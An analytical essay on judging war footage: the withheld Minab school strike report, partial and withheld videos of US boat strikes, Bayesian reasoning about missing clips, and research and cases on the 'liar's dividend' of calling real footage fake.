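The Bloomberg story is the fullest account of the findings. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) summarises it as blaming flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. Crust News is a small site openly hostile to Trump, and it gets the order of events wrong at least once, saying that Trump first blamed Iran after the Tomahawk footage appeared. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also reports the planned delay, but both articles rely on Bloomberg, so they count as one source.

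The claim of an intelligence failure has somewhat better support. In a separate CNN report, three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's own software for developing targets. The claim about AI is harder to assess, since the summary doesn't explain what the AI did.

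Congress has pressed for the report without success. Six Democratic senators asked for an explanation in March. In June a draft of the Senate's annual defence bill included a provision that would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget unless he handed over details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). It also called for the full, unedited videos of the boat strikes. In July Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a further demand from senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand. *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026), published by Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes a letter with 25 signatories.

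As of early December 2026, a month after the midterms, the Pentagon does not seem to have published the report or a summary of it. The public therefore has no official American account of how many missiles were aimed at the school, what images the planners used or who approved the target.

The number of deaths is also less certain than the attribution. Early Iranian figures ranged from 165 to 180. A government spokeswoman said 168 pupils and 14 staff had died, but the Minab prosecutor's final count was 156, including 120 pupils. The prosecutor listed 73 boys and 47 girls, although most news reports called it a girls' school. Evidence about a missile can't establish how many people died or who they were, and Iran controlled access to the graves and hospital records.

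### Tracing what state media reported

Iranian and Russian state media covered the inquiry heavily, and much of their coverage was based on American journalism. A reader can often avoid the state outlet's framing by reading the original article.

Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from Iran's English-language state broadcaster, is based on CNN's report about the bypassed warnings, so the claim is as reliable as CNN's three sources. The phrase "triple-tap" implies three successive strikes and needs separate support, and the UN mission found only two hits on the school. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from a Russian state agency, also relays CNN. The October statement that the inquiry was continuing comes from RIA Novosti, another Russian state agency, but it quotes remarks Hegseth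 made to a group of reporters, which would be risky to invent.

One claim can't be traced in this way. In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) said that American officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible. It attributed this to unnamed officials involved in the internal investigation. CNN's sources said "within a week", which is compatible with "within hours" but doesn't confirm it. If Press TV is right, the military knew the answer for days before Trump blamed Iran. Without an original report to check, the claim is a lead for reporters to follow and not yet evidence of a cover-up.

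## When footage is partial or missing

Governments decide which strike videos to publish and where each clip starts and stops. This selective release can mislead viewers even when every frame is authentic, and tools that detect synthetic video can't catch it. Investigators have to work out what other footage probably exists and why the public hasn't seen it.

Missing footage matters most at sea, where investigators have little other evidence. "The ocean swallows up all the information we would usually rely on," Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, says in The Intercept's *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (2026). A year into the American campaign, Airwars had names for only 26 of the 227 dead.

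### Signs that footage is missing

| What happened | Signs | Possible innocent reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the strike | The weapon came from far away and no aircraft was watching; officials say they have no video | Cloud, or no aircraft to spare |
| The government has a recording but withholds it | Officials or lawmakers describe watching it; an agency refuses a request on secrecy grounds | Protecting sensors and tactics |
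| The government released part of it | Cuts; jumps in the on-screen data; a clip that ends at impact; a statement that mentions survivors nobody can see | Keeping the clip short |
| The government released it late | The statement came first, and the video days or months afterwards | A slow security review |

The wording of a refusal can be a good clue to whether footage exists. An agency that says it is withholding a video to protect national security has confirmed that the video exists, whereas one that says it found no records has not.

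Investigators can sometimes work out how much time was cut from a clip. If the clip runs for 12 seconds while the on-screen clock advances by 40 seconds, then 28 seconds are missing. Militaries usually remove the clock, but investigators can use moving objects instead. If a boat travelling at 15 metres a second jumps 150 metres between two frames, about 10 seconds are missing. A sudden change of zoom, or a switch from white-hot to black-hot, is more ambiguous, because the camera operator could have changed the setting during recording. A clip doesn't show how long the recording continued after the last frame, so unless the military has published a hash commitment to the whole recording, outsiders depend on people who have seen it.

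An editor may cut a video only to remove long stretches of open water, so a cut alone is not evidence of deception. The cut matters if the missing part would change what a viewer concludes.

A recording may also no longer exist. In mid-October 2025 two men survived an American strike on a semi-submersible vessel, and the US Navy held them on a warship before sending them home. According to later reports, personnel aboard the USS Iwo Jima were ordered to delete photos and video of the men. American Oversight, a watchdog group, warned the National Archives in December that deleting the images could break federal records law. The Archives declined in March 2026 to open a case, but the Navy has since referred to an "ongoing investigation". It is not publicly known whether any images were deleted.

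### The follow-up strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025 Donald Trump used Truth Social to announce the first boat strike. According to Just Security's *Timeline of Vessel Strikes and Related Actions* (2025), he posted a short clip of a small vessel that seemed to explode in flames. He wrote that the strike had killed 11 "terrorists" in international waters who were taking drugs to the United States. A Venezuelan minister dismissed the clip as AI-generated, but the more serious problem was that it ended too early.

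Admiral Frank Bradley, who then headed the Joint Special Operations Command, had ordered the attack, and the navy commandos of SEAL Team 6 carried it out. The first missile killed nine people and overturned the boat. Two men pulled themselves onto a piece of the hull and drifted for about 45 minutes. Bradley consulted his legal adviser, as he had before the first missile, and then ordered a second missile, which killed both men. Two more missiles sank what was left.

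The clip therefore omitted three of the four missiles. The explosion was real and the figure of 11 deaths was correct, but a viewer given both would naturally conclude that the explosion had killed all 11 people.

Reporters learned of the second strike from people with inside knowledge, not by studying the clip. Within days, The Intercept reported a follow-up strike, but the story had little effect until 28 November, when the *Washington Post* published a fuller account. The *Post*'s sources said that Pete Hegseth had given an order to kill everyone on board. A Pentagon spokesman called the account "completely false", but on 1 December, three months after the attack, the White House confirmed the second strike, which had killed two of the 11 people on board. Bradley later told lawmakers that Hegseth had given no such order, so the Pentagon's denial may have been right about the order even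 though the second strike was real.

### What lawmakers saw

On 4 December Bradley and General Caine privately briefed senior lawmakers and showed them a longer recording. The Intercept's *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes* quotes Adam Smith, the most senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, as saying there were 48 minutes of video of the two men. Three other people familiar with the briefings said the gap between the strikes was about 45 minutes. One of them said the military had a clear view of the men for at least 35 minutes of that time, after the smoke had lifted.

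Accounts of the recording agree on many details. The men were on the wreck of a capsized boat and waved at something overhead. Officials cited by The New York Times (2025) said no other boats or unidentified aircraft were in sight. A source cited by Cyprus Mail said the men were shirtless, unarmed, and without visible communications equipment.

There is less agreement about what the men were doing:

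- **Trying to right the boat.** Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, said they were trying to flip it back over so that they could "stay in the fight". The source in Cyprus Mail also described them trying to flip it. But one of The Intercept's sources said they "certainly did not".
- **Waving.** Military officers suggested that the men could have been signalling to other traffickers. Some people who saw the video thought they were surrendering, and others thought they were asking for rescue. The New York Times added that the video doesn't clearly show whether they had seen the American aircraft.
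- **Posing a threat.** Bradley believed that cocaine was still in the floating part of the hull, and that the men could drift ashore or meet another vessel. Smith found it "very hard to imagine" how two men in that condition could return to any sort of fight.

The *Times* also noticed that people who accepted the administration's legal case for the campaign tended to accept its reading of the waving. Publishing the recording would therefore not end the argument, and video can't show whether there is cocaine inside a hull. But ordinary viewers could probably judge for themselves whether two men spent part of 45 minutes trying to turn over a boat. That is a good reason to publish the recording, because people who have apparently seen it, or been briefed on it, now contradict each other.

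Viewers also could not tell from the clip who was on board. According to The Intercept, Rear Admiral Brian Bennett, who oversees special operations for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, admitted in a classified briefing that some of the 11 could have been human trafficking victims. Zeteo's *Tracking Every US Strike on Boats in the Caribbean and Pacific* adds that the boat was heading for Suriname, not the United States.

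### The dispute over the full recording

Hegseth announced on 16 December 2025 that the Pentagon would not publish the unedited footage. The next day Congress approved the annual defence bill, which withholds a quarter of his travel budget until the Pentagon gives lawmakers unedited videos of the strikes. Trump signed it on 18 December, according to *All the U.S. military strikes against alleged drug boats* (Barajas, 2025). The provision does not require the Pentagon to release the footage to the public.

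Making the money conditional on delivery of the unedited videos does not seem to have worked quickly. A draft of the Senate's next defence bill, in June 2026, included another request for the videos, and in September The Intercept still described the condition as in place.

Two lawsuits seek the footage under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Savage and the *New York Times* filed the earlier one, which he announced in *New FOIA Lawsuit* (Savage, 2025). It asks for the full surveillance videos of the first strike and of the two strikes in which the government had announced survivors by then. *Feds Say NYT Boat Strike Video Request Risks Security Harm* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that the Pentagon told a federal judge in New York on 12 June 2026 that it had rightly withheld footage to protect national security.

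The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, sued in 2026 for the footage of 2 September. The Pentagon has denied POGO's request, and POGO says in *Pentagon Refuses Legal Demand to Release Video* that it will keep fighting in court. No judge seems to have ruled on the footage in either case by early December.

The Pentagon's argument has some merit. A long, sharp recording could reveal how much detail the sensor captures and how the crew tracks a boat and chooses when to fire. But this is a much weaker reason to withhold a degraded copy. The military could shrink and blur the missing 45 minutes of footage until the quality matched the clip Trump posted. The length of the wait is also no longer secret, since lawmakers have described it on television.

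POGO points out that the military had already released at least 46 clips of boat strikes, including one of the first missile on 2 September. It also cites a directive that bars the government from keeping information classified to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. The clips show that the Pentagon is willing to publish the moment of a strike, but they don't prove that releasing a longer recording would be harmless. POGO's view that the Pentagon fears a backlash is plausible, but hard to prove without seeing the recording or the discussions about releasing it.

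A judge could examine the video in private. On 30 September 2026, in a separate case about the secret Justice Department memo that justifies the strikes, a federal judge in New York rejected several of the government's reasons for secrecy and ordered it to hand over the memo for private review, according to ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). The decision relied partly on a finding that the Pentagon had treated the memo as its working law. That finding could not apply to a video, so the ruling is a weak guide to what will happen to the footage.

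### How many boat strikes have a public video

Officials posted one video for each of 63 attacks between 2 September 2025 and 14 July 2026, according to *Killing Spree*, a report for the Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA) (Isacson and Walsh, 2026). WOLA's running list (2025) had reached 70 attacks by 30 November 2026. At least two of the seven later attacks, those of 25 August and 30 November, also have public footage.

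| Period | Attacks WOLA counted | Public video confirmed | Not confirmed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 to 14 July 2026 | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| 15 July to 30 November 2026 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 65 | 5 |

The other five probably have videos too, since Axios' *U.S. keeps bombing boats in Caribbean with little public scrutiny* (2026) describes footage with boilerplate text as Southern Command's normal practice. Other trackers' totals differ slightly. By early September, The Intercept had counted 68 attacks and WOLA had counted 65.

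The 63 videos show that almost every announced strike has a video, but they don't show how often strikes in general do. The count starts from public announcements, so it would probably miss an attack on a boat that the military never announced. Isacson and Walsh say they can't be certain that the announcements are complete. In April 2026 Southern Command told the Pentagon's inspector general that it could not provide a publicly releasable account of all its strikes and interdictions.

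The count also treats a few seconds of video as equal to a full record, even though a clip that ends at the explosion doesn't show what happened to any survivors. By July, official announcements or news reports had revealed that 28 of the 224 people on board the boats survived the first hit, and that only three of those 28 were rescued alive.

Written statements can leave out just as much. On 30 December 2025 American forces attacked three boats travelling together. Southern Command first said that it had killed three people on one boat and that an unspecified number had jumped from the other two. According to an Intercept article archived by Airwars, the command's spokesman gave the number who jumped only after reporters asked about gaps in its figures. Eight people had jumped, four from each boat, and the Coast Guard took almost 45 hours to start searching the area. All eight are presumed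 dead, which brings the toll from three to 11.

### How much a missing video proves

It is tempting to reason that a government would have published the video if its claim were true. That argument needs four premises:

1. The military recorded the strike.
2. It usually publishes recordings of such strikes.
3. Publishing this one would cost it little.
4. The recording would support the claim if the claim were true.

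The lack of a video may mean very little if the strike was unlikely to be filmed, if the military never publishes its footage, or if footage wouldn't show what is being claimed. A cruise missile, for example, can hit a building with no aircraft overhead to film it. And a picture of a warehouse roof exploding does little to support even a true claim about what was inside.

The strength of missing video as evidence against a government's account of a strike depends on how often the government releases video when its account is accurate, compared with when it is false. Suppose it releases video for 90% of accurate accounts and 30% of false ones. Video is then missing for 10% of accurate accounts and 70% of false ones, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 70 ÷ 10 = 7 in favour of a false account. An analyst who began with a 10% suspicion that the account was false, or odds of 1 to 9, should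 move to odds of 7 to 9, or about 44%.

The table compares this with two other invented governments. The analyst starts with a 10% suspicion each time.

| Release habit | Video released if the description is accurate | Video released if it is false | Suspicion with no video | Suspicion with a video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes its successes | 90% | 30% | 44% | 3.6% |
| Rarely publishes | 10% | 5% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
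| Publishes almost everything | 98% | 95% | 22% | 9.7% |

If a government rarely publishes strike footage, an analyst can infer almost nothing from a missing video, but a video it does release is some evidence for its claim. Another clip from a government that publishes almost everything adds little, because the government would probably have posted one whether or not the claim was true.

The bottom row is probably closest to the American boat strikes when the claim is that a boat carried drugs. An officer who mistakenly believes that a fishing boat is full of cocaine will release the clip as readily as one who is right. The release rates for accurate and false descriptions could easily be identical, in which case neither a video nor its absence would be evidence about the cargo.

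A clip's contents can be more informative. On 22 October 2025 Hegseth posted a 26-second video of a strike in the Pacific that ended with white packages floating in the water. Barajas mentions such packages for no other video in his list, which runs to the end of 2025. The post shows that the Pentagon was willing to publish some of the aftermath when the pictures seemed to help its case.

The other boats may still have carried drugs, which can burn, sink or float out of the frame. If packages were visible in 10% of clips of drug boats and in no other clips, a clip without packages would raise the probability that the boat carried no drugs from 50% to only 53%.

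### Strikes announced without a video

The absence of an announcement or footage is useful evidence when a claimed strike may never have happened. On 5 October 2025 Trump told sailors that "we did another one last night". The military announced no strike on 4 October and released no footage of one. Just Security lists the strike as unconfirmed and suggests that Trump may have misspoken or meant the strike of 3 October.

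If an analyst gave Trump's remark a 50% chance of being accurate, and a real strike a 5% chance of producing no announcement or video, the absence of both would lower the probability of a real strike to about 5%. This assumes that if Trump was mistaken, there would be nothing to announce. If the military kept quiet about 30% of its strikes, the probability would be 23%. Without a complete official list of strikes, nobody can say which figure is closer.

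The strike of 10 November 2025 shows how the same reasoning can raise a false alarm. Zeteo's list of announcements up to 29 December 2025 mentions footage in 22 of its 23 entries. The exception is the announcement of this strike, listed under 12 November, which said that four people had died in the Caribbean. Under the invented figures for a government that publishes its successes, an analyst's suspicion should have risen from 10% to 44%.

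The clip may have been missing for a mundane reason. Hegseth or Trump had announced the earlier strikes, but Zeteo notes that Southern Command announced this one, and a change of press office could easily delay a clip. Isacson and Walsh's total of 63 videos for 63 attacks suggests that one did appear later, and no reporting seems to have described this strike as different from the rest. An analyst who notices a missing clip should first find out how long the government normally takes to publish and whether the people responsible have changed.

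Intelligence agencies normally keep covert operations secret, so there is usually no practice of releasing footage of them. In late December 2025, Trump said that the United States had "hit" a place in Venezuela where boats load up with drugs. CNN and other outlets then reported that the CIA had carried out the strike, according to Barajas. Neither Barajas nor Zeteo mentions any footage. An analyst would expect no footage whether or not Trump described the target correctly.

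The withheld recording of 2 September is harder to judge by this method. The military certainly made it, and if Cotton's reading is right, publishing it would help the Pentagon. But the Pentagon doesn't normally publish long recordings of a strike's aftermath, and it says releasing this one would do harm. Its refusal is therefore modest evidence at best that the recording contradicts its account. The descriptions from people who watched the recording are much stronger evidence. They establish that two men were alive on the wreckage long after the public clip ended, which nobody could have inferred from the refusal alone.

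## The liar's dividend: dismissing real footage as fake

A government can withhold its own recordings of a strike, but it can't withhold footage filmed by witnesses, journalists or an enemy. It can still claim that this footage is fake, and any benefit it gains from doing so is called the liar's dividend. Experiments show that the tactic can work, though more reliably against written reports than against video. People have often called real footage fake in recent wars, but there is little evidence of how many people they persuaded.

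### The argument

The term comes from Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, a law review article about realistic digital fakes of things people never said or did. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Somebody has done something wrong, and a genuine recording shows it.
2. The public has learned that software can make convincing fakes.
3. People who know this are readier to doubt any recording, because they can't easily tell a genuine one from a fake.
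4. When the wrongdoer calls the genuine recording a fake, some of these people believe it or stop being sure.
5. People who aren't sure are less likely to hold the wrongdoer to account.

A wrongdoer gains by dismissing real footage as fake. Chesney and Citron add that this gain grows as the public learns more about fakes, so a successful education campaign would also help liars.

The third premise describes something partly reasonable, since a clip from an unknown source is weaker evidence once fakes are easy to make. But the wrongdoer's denial should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government dismisses as fake every fake video of its crimes and 80% of the genuine ones. A denial is then 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 times as likely for a fake video as for a genuine one, so a viewer who began with a 10% suspicion that a video was fake should raise it to about 12%. A lying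 government benefits if viewers raise their suspicion further than that.

An ordinary denial, such as "we bombed nobody", makes no claim about the recording and doesn't depend on AI. Publishing a fake adds false evidence instead of discrediting real evidence. Chesney and Citron note that a liar could do both at once by producing a fake video that contradicts the real one. Someone who mistakes a real clip for a fake isn't lying, but the effect on other viewers may be the same, and outsiders can rarely tell the mistake from a lie.

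A false claim that footage is fake can help the person making it even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) makes this point about the International Criminal Court. Saying that a video might be AI-generated takes one sentence, but answering may require the original file, records from the platform and an expert witness. The accused gains time while the other side does this work, so a liar in court may not need the fourth premise.

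### What the experiments found

For *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but 3,467 were assigned a short video.

In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others read a statement written by the researchers that falsely claimed the story or video was fake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other rallied supporters against the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

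The table shows how much each false claim raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 "medium".

| Format and date | Claim that played on uncertainty | Claim that blamed opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Text, four experiments combined | 0.17 | 0.21 |
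| Video, February 2021 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Video, November 2022 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

For scandals reported in text, the gains are substantial for a single short statement. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim in response.

The results for video don't rule out a small dividend. The first experiment had only about 420 people in each video group, and by a rough calculation, groups of that size would reveal a true gain of 0.1 only about a third of the time.

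It is also unclear why one claim worked against video in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people may have known more about deepfakes by then, as the share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%. But greater awareness should also have made the claim that played on uncertainty more effective, and it still had no measurable effect. Their other suggestion, that the midterm elections had just sharpened party loyalties, fits the pattern better.

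Only one of the experiments tested whether falsely calling a scandal fake works better than an ordinary denial, and it used text, not video. Among 2,996 people, the false claim beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations. It beat an ordinary denial by 0.06, which could easily be chance. The experiments therefore show that lying about a scandal can work, but not that the existence of convincing fakes makes the lie more effective.

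It is also unclear from the experiments whether the lie changes what people believe. In the last experiment, 44% of those who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with about 36% of those who read a false claim. Three earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no clear effect on belief. Politicians may therefore gain partly by giving supporters an excuse to stay loyal.

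A later experiment did find a dividend for video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026) showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech. Participants were told to imagine a social media post claiming that the politician was drunk, then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false statement rated the politician's leadership ability at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology.

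But an apology admits the offence, so the 1.22-point gap may largely reflect the damage done by confessing. Only 0.20 points of it were linked to suspicion that someone had manipulated the video. A comparison with silence or a plain denial would have been more informative.

People who had just read a politician's apology for what a clip showed still gave the clip an average rating of 4.1, on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated". Many of them weren't sure it was real, which gives some support to the third premise, that people now doubt recordings in general.

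### From a politician's scandal to an air strike

No published experiment seems to test the liar's dividend on strike footage. The surveys show that a false claim can win sympathy within minutes, but there are several reasons not to apply their numbers to a war.

The videos in Schiff and colleagues' experiments showed a politician's face and voice. A strike clip is often a silent grey picture from an unknown aircraft, so it should be easier to dismiss. But participants answered right after reading the denial. In a war, viewers may have weeks to learn about wreckage, satellite images and witnesses, so a denial that works at first could fail later. In one experiment, a fact-check removed the gain from the denial, although that gain had been only 0.08.

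The surveys also measured support, but investigators want to know whether people believe the strike happened. A citizen can accept that their air force bombed a hospital and still support the government.

Wartime loyalties also differ from party loyalties. False claims raised support for a politician even among people from the other party, by 0.17 standard deviations when the claim blamed opponents. Ukrainians probably wouldn't respond as favourably to false claims from the Russian defence ministry.

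### What people wrote during the wars in Ukraine and Sudan

*Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023) examines how Twitter users talked about deepfakes during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The researchers collected 4,869 tweets from the first seven months of 2022 that contained the word "deepfake" along with "Zelensky", "Putin" or "Ukraine". They removed spam, bare links to news stories, and tweets in languages other than English, French and German, which left 1,231. One researcher sorted these by theme, regularly consulting the rest of the team.

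Sixty of the tweets wrongly called real media fake, while only 11 correctly identified a deepfake. Many of the false accusations concerned a video in which a flaw in the recording made Vladimir Putin's hand seem to pass through a microphone. Another 85 tweets expressed a general loss of trust in footage of the war, and 21 called the whole war a deepfake.

This is good evidence that people made such accusations, but not of how common they were. The search found only people who used the word "deepfake", so it missed anyone who had been fooled by one without knowing it. It also left out Russian and Ukrainian speakers, who had the most at stake. Only two incidents in the data involved combat footage. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether deepfakes made these users distrustful or whether they were already distrustful and had a new word for footage they doubted.

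*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) describes a false denial during Sudan's civil war that few commenters believed. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol posted that a genuine leaked recording of him and other political figures was AI-generated. Of the 105 most-liked comments that Mohamed examined, 96 expressed distrust of his statement and two expressed belief in it.

Commenters most often argued that the recording was too complicated for AI, with inside jokes and voices talking over each other. That argument was sensible in 2023 but is much weaker now. Others simply said that Ardol had a bad reputation.

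Commenters also relied on reputation when the recording really was fake. In March 2024 an Israeli presenter shared an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief seeming to discuss attacks on civilians. About 82% of the 106 comments expressed distrust of the post, but only 10% of the reasons Mohamed recorded mentioned AI. The largest share, 37%, were attacks on the presenter's reputation or motives. Some people believed the recording and argued that the general had been right.

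The most-liked comments under a post are not a fair sample of Sudanese opinion, and neither recording was of a strike. But if these commenters are at all typical, whether people believe a false denial depends more on whether they already trust the person making it than on how realistic fakes have become.

### Venezuela and the first boat video

Donald Trump posted the video of the first American boat strike on 2 September 2025. The same day Freddy Ñáñez, Venezuela's communications minister, wrote on X that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had given Trump an AI video as "proof". Ñáñez said the use of AI was "thus proven" and quoted an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini. But according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, the quoted answer was only that the video was "most likely" AI-generated and that Gemini could not confirm which tools had made it.

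Gemini's reasons were poor. It cited an explosion that looked like a cartoon and water that looked unnatural, but any compressed drone footage could look that way. It also listed the word "UNCLASSIFIED" on the screen as a sign of AI, though a real military video cleared for release might well carry that label. Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump’s Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers Is AI* reports that Grok gave one user a similar answer, so anyone who asked both chatbots could have mistaken the second answer for independent confirmation.

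Stewart, Ali and Holland (2025) reported that Reuters had examined the video, partly with a manipulation-detection tool, and found no evidence of manipulation, but said it was still checking. Detectors miss many fakes, so this result was only weak evidence that the video was real.

Venezuela's own government soon provided better evidence. On 11 September the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, said on state television that the Americans had "openly confessed to killing 11 people". Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges* quotes him as saying that officials had made inquiries in the towns where the missing men's families lived, and that none of the dead were drug traffickers or members of the gang Trump had named. He called the attack murder. The government could hardly keep calling the video fake while accusing the United States of the killings it showed.

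The denial therefore lasted nine days at most, and Venezuela seems to have gained little from it. It may have briefly cast doubt on Trump's story, which also accused Venezuela's president of controlling the gang. But Ñáñez had told people not to believe a video that was some of the best available evidence for the murder charge. The United States may have gained more, because the argument about AI drew attention to whether the video was real and away from what it left out, including the follow-up strike that killed two survivors.

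This case doesn't fit Chesney and Citron's argument very well. In their version, the wrongdoer calls the recording fake. Here the attacker proudly published the recording, and its opponent called it fake. Ñáñez may also have believed Gemini's output, in which case he was careless rather than lying.

Trump came closer to describing the actual tactic that week, when reporters asked him about a video of somebody throwing things from a White House window. He cast doubt on the video, though a spokesperson had already confirmed it was real, and said that if something "really bad" happened, he should perhaps blame AI.

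### Photographs from Minab and Tehran

Days after missiles hit the school in Minab in February 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, with Mahsa Alimardani, 2026) reports that later checks confirmed the photograph was real.

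There is no sign that the American or Israeli government started this accusation, though both stood to gain from it. Opponents of Iran's government made it, and they had some reason to distrust the government's evidence, since it had spent decades dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. Bereaved families faced claims that their children's graves were propaganda. Investigators, who had satellite images and other evidence of the strike, did not accept the accusation, but it is unclear how many of the original accounts' followers saw the correction.

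Other accusations came with what looked like scientific proof. On 1 March a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran, and the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed the victims for a state-affiliated news agency. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and said the photographs were very likely AI-generated. A real forensic heatmap highlights the parts of a picture that look irregular. Two specialists examined the posted heatmaps for *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026). One said they didn't pick out any meaningful flaws, and the other thought the heatmaps themselves were AI-generated.

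Kouchari had edited his pictures heavily, which may have made them look less natural. He posted the originals beside the edited versions, but predicted that this wouldn't persuade his accusers, and later deleted the post. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had already provided better evidence by taking pictures of the same scene seconds later from another position. Both men's work went through the same agency, so they weren't fully independent, but a forger would have had to invent two matching sets of pictures.

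The X account that called the *New York Times* photograph of crowds in Tehran fake misused a real forensic method, error level analysis. The method recompresses a picture and maps how much each part changes, because a pasted-in area may change differently from the rest. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons. A screenshot is a new file with its own compression, so the result reveals almost nothing about the original photograph.

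The thread drew more than 600,000 views. The *Times* explained the error, but anlen and Alimardani write that many Iranians abroad had already accepted the accusation. This is plausible, but they give no data on how many people believed it, and viewing the thread doesn't imply agreement. The Iranian government's opponents had the most to gain from doubts about the size of a crowd celebrating its new leader. The picture didn't show a strike, so the case is mainly useful as a warning about technical-looking graphics.

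### Disbelief in Iran in June 2025

Doubt can also do harm when nobody has called a particular video fake. During the war of June 2025, some Iranians didn't believe the strikes were dangerous or killing civilians. Rigot and Alimardani write that these people assumed their government was exaggerating or inventing the deaths, until they saw the consequences for themselves. Many also distrusted Israel's warnings to leave parts of Tehran. Some warnings were vague or came in the middle of the night during an internet blackout, and AI-generated emergency alerts and faked official messages were circulating alongside the real ones.

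According to the Carnegie Endowment, the man who filmed smoke over Evin prison lived in a Tehran neighbourhood that Israel had hit in its first wave of strikes, and he had to make sense of conflicting accounts during blackouts.

The attackers could gain from this disbelief, because people who doubt reports of civilian deaths are less likely to protest about them. It hurt Iran's government, whose past lies made true reports less credible. But the people most at risk were those who might stay in a dangerous place because they thought the danger was propaganda. They stopped doubting it when they experienced it themselves, by which time they were already in danger.

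Decades of official lying would probably have produced much the same reaction to reports without pictures, so it would be a stretch to blame AI for most of this disbelief. The account shows that some Iranians felt this way, but there doesn't seem to be a survey of how many.

### Objections

**States denied evidence long before AI.** Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". In 2017, a Spanish foreign minister called photographs of police violence in Catalonia fake. Neither needed realistic AI video to make the claim. The experiment that compared a claim of fakery with a plain denial found no clear difference between the two.

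AI has nevertheless made it easier to produce a denial that sounds informed. Assad had to offer his own opinion, but Ñáñez could paste in a chatbot's list of visual flaws, and the X user in the Niloofar Square case could add coloured maps. Deniers also no longer need to explain who could have made such an expensive forgery. It is still unproven whether these denials persuade more people.

Most of the evidence from wars consists of individual cases rather than measurements, and the cases are probably a biased sample. Researchers can only list a false denial once somebody has shown that the footage was real. If a denial succeeded completely, everyone would remember the real video as a fake, and it might appear in a database of deepfakes. The cases therefore can't show that false denials usually fail.

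They do show that people make such accusations in wars, and what material the accusers use. To measure the effect experimentally, researchers could show people authentic strike clips followed by silence, a plain denial, a claim that the clip is AI-generated, or the same claim with a chatbot's reasons attached, then ask whether the strike happened and ask again a week later. They would need about 1,600 people in each group, or roughly 6,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. That is less than half the number Schiff and colleagues surveyed.

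**Warnings about fakes may increase the doubt that liars exploit.** This follows from Chesney and Citron's argument, and there is some evidence for it. Twomey and colleagues cite an experiment in which training helped people identify deepfakes but made them 9% worse at recognising real videos. They also found that when Ukraine's government published educational fakes and computer-generated scenes, some Twitter users became more suspicious of its real evidence.

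Training can help people catch more fakes while making their accusations of fakery weaker evidence. If people call 60% of fakes and 23% of real clips AI-generated, and training raises both figures by ten percentage points, the likelihood ratio of an accusation falls from 60 ÷ 23 = 2.6 to 70 ÷ 33 = 2.1.

The kind of warning seems to matter. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) reports three experiments with deepfakes of people appearing to admit wrongdoing. A specific warning that the video was fake made participants more likely to believe that it was. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not, but it still made participants less convinced of the person's guilt. That effect was useful here because the videos were fake, but it would help the guilty if it also applied to genuine videos, which these experiments didn't test.

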